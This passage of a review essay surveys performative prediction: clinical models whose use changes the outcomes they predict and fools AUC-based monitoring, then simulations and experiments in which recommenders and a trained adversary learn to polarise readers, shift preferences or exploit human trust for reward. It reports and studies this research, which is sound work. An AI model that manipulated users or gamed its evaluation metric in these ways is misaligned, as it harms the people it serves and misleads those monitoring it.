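Van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint shows that, because the model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of two proportions: the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of those who died who had the lower one. Before the change, these are 60 out of 110 and 50 out of 90, which average 0.55. Afterwards they are 60 out of 90 and 70 out of 110, which average 0.65, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more people have died.

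The main theorem covers a deliberately simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the feature that the model uses each have two possible values. It makes three assumptions:

- Before the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, it treats only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

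Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if its use makes outcomes worse for at least one group, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once it is in use. They prove that some models are both. In this setting, only one group's treatment changes, so harm to that group also makes the average outcome worse.

They also work out what a change in AUC means in each case:

| What the model predicts | Past policy | New policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
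|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something good, such as survival | Treat everyone | Treat those likely to do well | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Something good, such as survival | Treat no one | Treat those likely to do well | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Something bad, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Something bad, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

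The table's conclusions hold because only one group's outcomes can change, and AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens. In the radiotherapy example, the patients with good forecasts are treated as before, so a wider gap must mean those with bad forecasts are doing worse. In the last row, the hospital starts treating people at high risk of a heart attack. If the treatment works, they have fewer heart attacks, the gap narrows and AUC falls. A hospital that took the lower AUC as a sign of failure might switch off a useful model.

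If a hospital withdraws a treatment from patients whom a model predicts are unlikely to survive, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of surviving, the model's AUC cannot fall after deployment. This is true however good or bad the model was at the start. If the hospital checks only whether AUC has fallen, the model will therefore always pass, even when patients with poor forecasts have lost an effective treatment.

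Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations and found that models could be harmful and self-fulfilling without extreme treatment effects or large differences in how the two groups respond. In some of these cases, AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient data, so they don't show how often this happens in hospitals. Doctors do, however, use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

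One simple case is enough to prove that a good AUC does not guarantee safety, so the theorem's narrow assumptions matter little if it is read as a warning. They matter much more when someone wants to use the table on a real ward. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others, so a new model may change the care of both groups at once, and a wider gap then doesn't show which group's outcomes changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies, and features with more than two values, to future work. They recommend the table only for reviewing models that a hospital introduced without a proper evaluation.

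### What calibration can detect

Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 30% did. In the theorem's setting, a model calibrated on old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment has not changed or has no effect on the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

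This conclusion is slightly too strong. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow tumours, their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but the decision would have spared 100 people the side effects of a treatment that did not help them. The theorem shows only that the model has not changed the outcome it predicts. The theorem also depends on the feature having two values. With more features, two kinds of patient can share a score, and the model can stay calibrated if one kind does better and the other does worse by the same amount.

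Poor calibration after deployment doesn't necessarily indicate harm either, because successful prevention also causes it. The direction of the error is more informative. If fewer patients survive than the model predicted, something has probably got worse, though the cause may be a harder winter or sicker patients rather than the model. Retraining the model on the new outcomes removes this error even if the harm continues. For example, a retrained radiotherapy model would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 30% of them would survive.

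### Retraining on altered records

Treatment affects the outcomes in medical records even before anyone deploys a model. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had received more intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model to decide who needed such care could have withheld the treatment that made these patients appear lower risk.

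A deployed model can change the outcomes recorded in the data later used to retrain it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) describes an alarm that prevents the bad outcome in everyone it flags. Developers then retrain the model on data from that period, and the new model predicts almost no risk for these people. It doesn't flag them, nobody intervenes, and the bad outcomes return. Retraining again would restore the original alarm, so the cycle could continue indefinitely.

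*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated the use and retraining of a mortality model, based on 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems. The researchers set the model's threshold so that it always flagged 90% of the patients who died. After a single round of retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9% to 39%. The simulation varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well their treatments worked.

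One model can also make another less accurate. When the simulated hospital already used a model for kidney injury, a mortality model built afterwards lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the hospital introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Even if developers never retrain a model, other models can therefore contaminate its data.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. It also proves that retraining on altered data can improve the guarantees on how well a model will generalise. Hospitals therefore need not always avoid such data, but they should know how the model altered them.

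### Whether a clinical model gains by swaying clinicians

All these effects can occur without any incentive for the model to cause them. To separate the two, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on existing data, and developers reduce it by learning from those data. The bracketed part is the change in error caused by the new model's effect on outcomes, and lowering it is called steering.

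Training once on old records, as with the sepsis model, can reduce only the first term, so it doesn't reward a model for swaying clinicians. Ordinary retraining is similar, since each round fits the model to a fixed set of records. It can gradually lead to a self-fulfilling prophecy, as in the ECMO example, but it never compares the outcomes that different models would cause.

The incentive appears when somebody does make that comparison. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital now treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 40%, and tries two models:

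| | Predicted survival, slow / fast | Who gets treatment | Actual survival, slow / fast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% / 50% | Everyone | 60% / 50% | 0.245 |
| Model B | 60% / 30% | Slow tumours only | 60% / 30% | 0.225 |

Both models are stable, and both are perfectly calibrated while in use. Model B has a lower error than Model A and a higher AUC (0.65 against 0.55). A hospital that kept the more accurate model would therefore keep B, although 20 more patients in every 200 die under B than under A. No model in this example has a lower performative risk than B, so B is also optimal by Perdomo and colleagues' definition.

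Choosing between alerts by their accuracy in use could also favour the less useful ones. A sepsis alert that leads to effective treatment prevents the cases it predicted, so it appears less accurate. An alert that clinicians ignore, or that comes too late to help, keeps its accuracy because it does not change the outcome.

A training method could also include such comparisons. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable models can be far from optimal and develops algorithms that minimise performative risk directly. Minimising this risk makes sense if the only goal is to predict well, but in a clinical model it would reward any change in care that makes patients' outcomes more predictable.

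There seems to be no documented case of a deployed clinical model learning to sway clinicians to raise its score. The evidence consists of theory and simulations, and most of it concerns side effects rather than learned steering. Hospitals are also poor settings for such learning because they update models slowly and compare few versions. The incentive would be more concerning if vendors began automatically choosing among many versions based on their accuracy in live use.

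### Predicting under a stated treatment

The most direct remedy is to predict what would happen to a patient under each available treatment. Such a model would predict a 50% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 30% without it for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for patients with slow-growing tumours. The hospital would then see which group to treat.

The necessary data are hard to find. The radiotherapy hospital had treated everyone, so it would have to get data on survival without treatment from elsewhere. Where doctors treated some patients and not others, developers can try to estimate the effect from existing records, but they must assume that they have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that this assumption may not hold, and that data from randomised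 trials are better.

### Monitoring and correction

Hospitals can also monitor patients' outcomes rather than a model's accuracy. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a principle from work on diagnostic guidelines that if a test doesn't improve outcomes that matter to patients, "there is no reason to use it, whatever its accuracy". Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring AI tools focused mostly on predictive performance. They suggest that hospitals may also need to track treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, including in subgroups chosen in advance. In the radiotherapy example, counting the survivors among patients with fast-growing tumours would have revealed the problem.

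Such counts are harder to interpret when other things change too, since outcomes may improve because of the season or a change in practice, as Ansari and colleagues point out. If outcomes don't improve, the model may still be accurate, but clinicians may not trust it or may have no effective treatment to offer. Adding treatment to the model as a feature can make matters worse, because doctors tend to treat sicker patients and the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

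Ansari and colleagues' own method estimates how many outcomes the model prevented and adds them to the number observed. Suppose a model flags 100 out of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 100 go on to have the predicted outcome. Its alerts seem to be right 20% of the time. If the extra treatment they prompted prevented another 30 cases, the alerts would have been right 50% of the time had nobody acted on them. In simulations, the method's estimates were close to the model's true accuracy. The method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and it assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts. For a hospital, the estimate of 30 prevented cases may be more useful than the corrected accuracy, because it measures the benefit to patients.

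Boeken and colleagues apply similar reasoning to retraining. They want an alarm to predict the risk a patient would face if the system were switched off. Data collected while the system was on are not enough to estimate that risk without further assumptions. They propose finding variables that capture the system's whole effect on the outcome, and measuring them both with and without the system. The patient's features and the treatment given may be enough if the system affects patients only by changing that treatment.

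Any such correction depends on knowing which patients a model's predictions have affected, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems track them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving those patients' outcomes less weight in retraining, or learning from cases in which doctors gave treatment despite a poor forecast. Giving outcomes less weight leaves less data to learn from, and patients treated despite a poor forecast may be unusual, since their doctors presumably saw some reason for hope.

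### Randomising

A randomised trial avoids most of these assumptions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and comparing their patients' outcomes. This measures the overall effect of using the model, including any automation bias among the staff. But trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the hospital's practice may have changed. Withholding a model's output for randomly chosen patients after deployment would allow continuous checks, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this becomes ethically difficult once clinicians rely on the output as part of standard care.

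Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for performative effects before a model exists. Researchers assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes that follow. If the outcome occurs with probability a after one prediction and b after the other, the smallest useful number of people in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

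Detecting a difference between 50% and 30% survival would take at least 47 patients per group, and a difference between 50% and 48% would take about 4,800. At these minimum sizes, the test would detect a real effect only about half the time. The method also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way, so it could miss an effect that helps some patients and harms others. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such experiments may be unethical in some settings. Giving a random forecast of death to a doctor who is deciding whether to continue treatment would be an obvious example.

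## Simulations of recommenders that learn to influence users

Outsiders can't retrain a live recommender to find out whether it learns to change its users, so researchers have trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes change by known rules. The debate relies mostly on three of these studies. In each, at least one recommender raised its score by changing what it was supposed to predict or serve.

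### A bad guess that pays off later

Krueger and colleagues began with two tests that involve no users. They made the tests so simple that any learner able to detect an incentive to change its own data would almost certainly act on it.

In the first, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, and its error is the sum of the two squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number stops the first from varying on the next round, which makes it trivial to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always guesses 0 for both has an average error of 2 per round. A learner that always guesses 0 for the first and slightly more than 0.5 for the second lowers its average error to about 1.25, even though it predicts the second number less accurately than it could.

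The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1, so a learner averages 0 per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. The test checks whether a myopic learner, designed to ignore future rewards, really does so, and the learner passes by defecting. For a recommender, cooperating would be like giving up a click now to make the user easier to get clicks from later.

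Learners given ordinary myopic training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which copies of the best learners regularly replace the worst. They ranked learners only by their score on the last step before each replacement. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often failed both tests.

Some algebra shows why ranking learners by a single step's reward is enough. A learner that cooperates with probability p probably did so last time too. On average, its past cooperation earns it p and its present cooperation costs it 0.5p, so its expected reward is

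p − 0.5p − 0.5 = (p − 1)/2,

which rises with p. The learner's own training registers only the cost of cooperating now. The ranking compares whole learners, and the more cooperative ones tend to come out ahead.

This also explains how the procedure could reveal the incentive even with an interval of one step, when its horizon was no longer than the learners' own. To check, Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into cooperating most of the time, and this failure persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. However, they had made this possible by starting the learner with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and with its previous move set to "cooperate". Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

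### Readers who are hard to predict

The third experiment in the same paper simulates a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step one reader arrives, usually from one of the more loyal types. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on an article according to her interests. The simulation then makes readers of her type more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article's topic, to represent people's tendency to choose outlets that suit them. It also slightly raises their interest in that topic, whatever it is, to represent the experiments in which repetition made false stories more believable.

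The network's training rewards it only for predicting clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, with 20 learners in each trial. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests change more in total. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

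Greater accuracy might by itself lead a recommender to change its readers more, so recommenders should be compared at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the learners from population-based training caused more change than ordinary learners did. Below 60% they caused less, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The results held only if the audience started out mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests, so they may not carry over to a service that people seldom leave.

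### Polarise first, then please

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated readers of political news. Each reader has separate probabilities of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. These start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for a "strong left" reader and 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1 for a "moderate left" reader. The other readers are two mirror-image right-wing types and a centrist. Whenever the recommender shows a left-wing reader a right-wing article, the reader's probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. Showing a right-wing reader a left-wing article has the mirror-image effect. Nothing else changes readers' tastes, so centrists never change and articles from a reader's own side have no effect.

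The rule draws on work by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. The simulation adds the assumption that polarized readers click more on their own side's articles.

The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each reader and receives a reward of 1 for every click. It uses Q-learning again, this time with future rewards counted almost in full. It observes only how many articles of each kind it has shown and how many of them the reader clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose plain Q-learning over the neural-network version common in industry because it provably converges on the best policy, so poor learning could not explain a failure to tamper.

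With left-wing readers, the trained recommender followed three phases:

- For roughly the first quarter, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles and so found out whom it was dealing with.
- In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these readers seldom clicked on.
- In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles to readers who had become keener on them.

The recommender did the opposite with right-wing readers and mostly showed the centrist reader centrist articles. The same phases appeared with readers who were absent from its training, including one who clicked on left-wing articles half the time and on other articles 5% of the time.

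Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong left reader's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by exactly 10%. Seven such articles would raise that chance from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. Compared with showing her left-wing articles from the start, the recommender would lose about 2 clicks over those seven recommendations and gain about 8 over the remaining 23. If right-wing articles had no effect on her, continuing to show them after the recommender had identified her politics would not increase her total clicks, so the second phase is good evidence of user tampering.

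It is less clear how much the tampering gained. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their learner converged on tampering in repeated training runs even though other policies did about as well. But the similar results could also mean that tampering gained little. The crude policy is an imperfect comparison, because on average about three of its ten random articles come from the side the reader opposes. These articles polarise her by accident, which raises the policy's later clicks. A cleaner test would train the same learner on readers who cannot be polarised.

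A recommender's owner could also seek such effects on purpose. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by this simulation, uses rewards designed to make recommenders shift users' political beliefs, towards polarization in one case and away from it in another. Sparr presents this as a warning about future misuse and doesn't claim that any platform does it.

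### Preferences on a circle

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues tested a myopic and a far-sighted recommender on the same simulated users. They represented tastes and items as directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's taste and the item she picks, so a perfect match scores 1 and an opposite scores −1. At each of ten steps, the user sees a feed with a mix of items and picks one, usually close to her taste.

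The simulated user's taste then shifts according to a rule from an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, though their current taste gets 90% of the weight. They also overestimate how much future feeds will resemble the most common items in the present one. A feed full of one kind of item therefore shifts users' tastes towards that kind.

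Carroll and colleagues started all users near 130° and created two places on the circle, at 80° and 270°, where users choose less randomly. A recommender can get more engagement from users in either place, and the most from those at 270°. When the feed was random, users stayed fairly spread out and drifted mostly towards the nearer place, 80°. The reinforcement learning recommender drove them towards 270° and concentrated them there. The myopic recommender also moved them towards 270°, but less strongly, even though its training didn't reward later engagement.

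To compare the two, the researchers scored the items that users picked in three ways and added up the results:

| How the items score, over ten steps | Myopic | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| By users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the tastes a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 |
| Total, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 |

The reinforcement learning recommender got 31% more engagement, but its total was 35% lower. A score near zero on the second row means that, on average, users ended up picking items they would originally have been indifferent to.

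The total behind the 35% figure includes engagement itself, which favours the reinforcement learner. Without engagement, the scores are 4.00 and −1.17. This gap is much wider, but expressing it as a percentage would mean little because one score is negative. The measure also penalises all departures from the two reference tastes, good or bad, so someone who came to love opera through a good recommendation would lower the score.

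### Influence written in by hand

All these systems could influence users because the researchers had written the influence into the simulation. Krueger and colleagues say the shift in their news site happens "by construction" and call the environment an "extremely crude representation of reality". Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to influence users, and that not all real settings will be like that.

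The simulations can be defended as tests of whether a learner will exploit influence where it exists, rather than whether people can be influenced. Krueger and colleagues tested whether population-based training increases a shift that would occur anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they wanted an environment in which a recommender could tamper with users, and did not try to model polarization in detail.

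This is a fair reply, but it makes some of the results less surprising. An algorithm that provably finds the best policy will polarise users whenever polarising them is best, and the researchers determined whether it was best when they chose the rule and the size of its effect. The prisoner's dilemma results seem more informative, because it was not obvious that learners trained to ignore the future would sacrifice present reward for future reward. The myopic recommender on the circle shows that removing the reward for later engagement can weaken a shift without preventing it. None of the three studies can establish how large the effects would be on a real platform.

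Carroll and colleagues also criticise earlier work, including the other two studies, for assuming complete knowledge of how preferences change. They propose learning this from logs of what users saw and chose, although they still have to assume how a user with given tastes picks from a feed. They tested the method on logs from simulated users they had written themselves, because they needed to know the users' true tastes to check the results. The learned model ranked recommenders in the right order but was too optimistic about the harmful one. When they trained an ordinary reinforcement learning recommender on the learned model, the model's estimate of its total on the measure above was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model might see that one recommender was worse than another but still underestimate the damage.

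The choice of rule can also determine the result. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that earlier models assume passive users, who consume everything recommended and are influenced by all of it. Its own simulated users can limit their opinion drift by consuming less, because the model draws on the psychological idea that people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change. None of the three studies gives users such a deliberate defence. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, compared simulated children's music preferences over time with real listening records, which led them to doubt that behavioural assumptions are a reliable way to model users.

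### Newer simulations

Simulations from 2025 and 2026 broadly suggest that feeds built around engagement can narrow what people see, polarise them or encourage compulsive use. But they mostly model changes that occur as a by-product, so they give little direct evidence that recommenders learn to change people to increase later reward.

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) varies how strongly a recommender favours content that users have already liked. Across 50 runs at each setting, a stronger preference for such content increased engagement. In one of the two starting populations, it also always increased polarisation and radicalisation. At the high end of the range, one measure of these effects rose by 69% and the other by 34%. The recommender doesn't plan ahead, and the modellers set the strength of its preference.

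*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who also learn, and who act partly from habit and partly from planning. A short session on the platform has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, with bad after-effects. The recommender gains a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user refuses. With the same recommender, users for whom Livella and colleagues assumed most content was addictive mostly ended up using the platform compulsively, while those for whom they assumed most content was not addictive gradually left.

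Language models can simulate users without an explicit rule for how their tastes change. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated 5,000 users choosing office products and 20,000 choosing toys and games. A language model wrote each user a profile from a real Amazon customer's history, picked one item from every list of recommendations, and periodically revised the profile to reflect its choices. The researchers retrained the recommenders on these choices after each of 15 rounds. Recommenders that generate a code for the next item generally kept users' recommendations more varied than traditional ones, which score items individually, and larger models preserved more access to niche products. These recommenders, too, learned only to predict the next choice. The simulated users also couldn't refuse to choose, and the instruction to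 revise their profiles encourages some of the drift that the simulation measures.

*SimUSER* (2025) provides some evidence that users simulated by language models are realistic. When its developers used them to choose a real recommender's settings, engagement and satisfaction improved, whereas settings chosen by a standard offline measure did no better than the existing system. This supports using simulated users to predict fairly immediate reactions, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict how tastes change over months. In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that most such simulations imitate short-term responses well but miss fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. They are promoting a rival design, but the weakness they describe is the one that matters for studying influence.

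Other errors bias results in different directions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that language models trained to behave well often drift towards consensus when they play social media users, which would hide polarization. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 70% of the simulated users' engagement in the control condition went to the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas a language model receives the whole feed as one long input and attends to it unevenly. Researchers testing a ranking could mistake this effect for the feed's influence on users.

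Language models make the influence harder to see in the code, but researchers' own choices can still produce the result. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) examines how far polarization in these simulations depends on how researchers construct the users' personas. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), the feed mildly favors posts that match a user's interests, as real feeds do, and the paper acknowledges that this alone could create echo chambers. The study therefore varied the size of the feed and the strength of that preference to see whether its findings held.

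*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a model with experiments in which real people respond to rankings that update as they click. Personalized rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarization compared with a neutral ranking. Because the experiments changed personalization and the reward for engagement together, they can't show how much each contributed.

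## Laboratory experiments on ordinary users

Researchers decide how simulated users change, but real people may respond differently. Laboratory experiments can test whether people without expert training respond to a displayed prediction, an order of search results or a schedule of rewards. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the direction of the influence, so the results show how far people can be swayed but provide little evidence about what recommenders learn to do.

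### Ratings that drift towards the prediction

Some recommenders display a prediction of the rating a user will give. That number can act as an anchor, pulling the user's later judgement towards it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this in three experiments with television programmes and jokes. They first published the results as *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, in workshop proceedings edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl (2011), and then in a journal as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

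In the first experiment, 206 people watched at least 20 minutes of the same sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them were also shown a number that the researchers said was a recommender's prediction of their rating, but was actually either 1.5 or 4.5, assigned at random. People who saw 4.5 before watching rated the episode 3.48 on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw 1.5 before watching and 3.22 for those who saw no prediction. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment.

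Showing the number after the episode, just before people rated it, shifted ratings about as much (3.43 against 2.88). The number therefore seems to affect people when they choose a rating rather than while they watch, which makes it less likely that the prediction changed how much they enjoyed the episode.

The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new people. The system predicted how each person would rate a programme they had not seen, based on their ratings of other programmes, and the person then watched it. The researchers showed some people the true prediction and others a number 1.5 stars too high or too low. On average, people rated the programme 0.40 stars above the true prediction if they had seen the inflated number and 0.12 stars below it if they had seen the deflated one, a gap of 0.53 standard deviations. Seeing the true prediction made no difference compared with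 seeing no prediction.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then 40 more with predictions displayed. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of those predictions by up to 1.5 stars. For every star of alteration, ratings moved an average of 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect was roughly proportional to the alteration, even when the alteration was small. The corresponding shifts were about 0.23 stars in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second. The effect varied a great deal from person to person, and a few people's ratings tended to move slightly away from the altered prediction.

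In the first experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues also told some viewers that the recommender was an early version whose predictions were tentative. Among these viewers, the high group gave 3.08 stars and the low group 2.83, which was not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that anchoring depends on how reliable a system seems. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They report a gap of 0.16 standard deviations, but their averages give about 0.27. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a fall in the gap from 0.70 to 0.25 stars would occur by chance about one time in five.

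### Prices, and lists without numbers

Recommendations can also change how much people are willing to pay, which is more serious than changing the star ratings they give. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, participants named prices for digital songs after seeing recommendations that the researchers had assigned at random or deliberately altered. Higher recommendations led to higher prices, even when participants had to listen to a song immediately before pricing it, so unfamiliarity with the product does not fully explain the effect. *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), an article from the Carlson School, the University of Minnesota's business school, puts the increase at 10–15% for each extra star.

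Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, found that seeing the average rating from other users biases people's own ratings about as much as seeing a personalized prediction does. Showing both did not add to the effect. They also tested "top-N" lists, which name the items a user is likely to prefer without showing a predicted rating for each, and found that these may reduce or eliminate the bias.

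The other items on a list can still influence which one people choose. In the same 2011 proceedings, Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig describe an online experiment with 535 valid sessions, in which participants imagined investing 5,000 euros. More of them chose mixed funds when the list also included shares, a riskier option with a higher return, because the funds then looked like a compromise between extremes. Most social media feeds show posts without predicted ratings, so they are more likely to influence users through the selection and order of posts than through anchoring.

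### How a pulled rating trains the next prediction

Recommenders that learn from ratings treat them as evidence of users' tastes. Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If the prediction shifts her rating as much as in the joke experiment, she gives the film 3.35. The prediction then appears to be off by 0.65 stars instead of 1, and its squared error appears to be 0.42 instead of 1. A company that tests its recommender on such ratings will overestimate its accuracy.

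The ratings also become less useful for finding people with similar tastes. A second user who likes the film slightly more and saw no prediction might also give it 3.35. A system that compares users' ratings would treat the two as agreeing.

This loop can correct itself. If the system replaced its prediction with her latest rating and asked her again, she would answer about 3.12 and then 3.04. As long as each star of error in the prediction moves her rating by less than one star, anchoring slows the correction without preventing it. But if a retailer deliberately displayed one star more than its current estimate every time, her ratings would settle at about 3.54, with 4.54 on the screen. Adomavicius and colleagues leave open how far repeated biased recommendations could pull people. This calculation gives a limit only if the strength of the pull and her underlying taste stay constant.

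### A machine that learns to steer

Nobody in these experiments asked a machine to find a way of influencing people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did so in three stages:

- They trained a neural network to predict people's next choices in a simple game, using records of ordinary play.
- They used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the "adversary", to steer that imitation of a person towards a goal.
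- They ran the trained adversary on new people.

Training the adversary directly on people would have been too slow because it needed a very large number of trials, so it was trained on a model that imitated them. A company could similarly use old logs to build a model of its users.

In the choice game, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw a smiling face if they had won a cent. Before each pick, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make people favour a particular square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the game. The imitation was built from records of 484 people, taken from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which launched a competition to compare psychological intuition with mathematical models as ways of influencing choices.

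The adversary got 157 new people to choose its target 70% of the time. Because the options had equal numbers of rewards, people might be expected to choose the target 50% of the time, which is the baseline Dezfouli and colleagues used. They did not test how much a simple hand-written reward schedule would have shifted the same people's choices, so the experiment does not show how much of the shift required machine learning.

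The adversary hid the other square's rewards. It rewarded choices of the target early, until a person had settled on it, and then assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to pick it. People who learned from experience that the target was more rewarding were reasoning sensibly from misleading evidence.

The adversaries were also less effective against learners they had not been trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, the simple learning algorithm used in some of the recommender simulations. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the model that imitated people to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on the model that imitated people succeeded only 55% of the time against Q-learning. A good model of the people concerned therefore seems to matter more than a generally persuasive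 strategy.

The second task measured self-control. Over 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw another, which appeared in 10% of trials. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. It learned from 770 people's records to put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced this order made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order. The increase was a modest 23%, but the adversary had no information about how any of the 139 were responding.

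The third experiment was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a participant received 20 units and could give any part of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings and another to make both players' earnings as equal as possible. They tested the first on 209 people and the second on 155. The selfish adversary earned significantly more than either the fair one or a partner that repaid at random. The fair adversary produced a smaller gap in earnings than the selfish adversary or the random partner.

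The selfish adversary began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It was rewarded only for money, and it earned more by building trust and then exploiting it. The recommender that polarised its simulated readers similarly gave up clicks early to get more later, but this experiment used real people, whose responses no researcher had programmed.

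The results are good evidence that a system without general intelligence can learn to steer people. They are weaker evidence about recommenders, which usually have other ways to succeed and do not receive a target choice for each user. The participants played for cents in games with at most a few options. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked.

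### Detecting the steering

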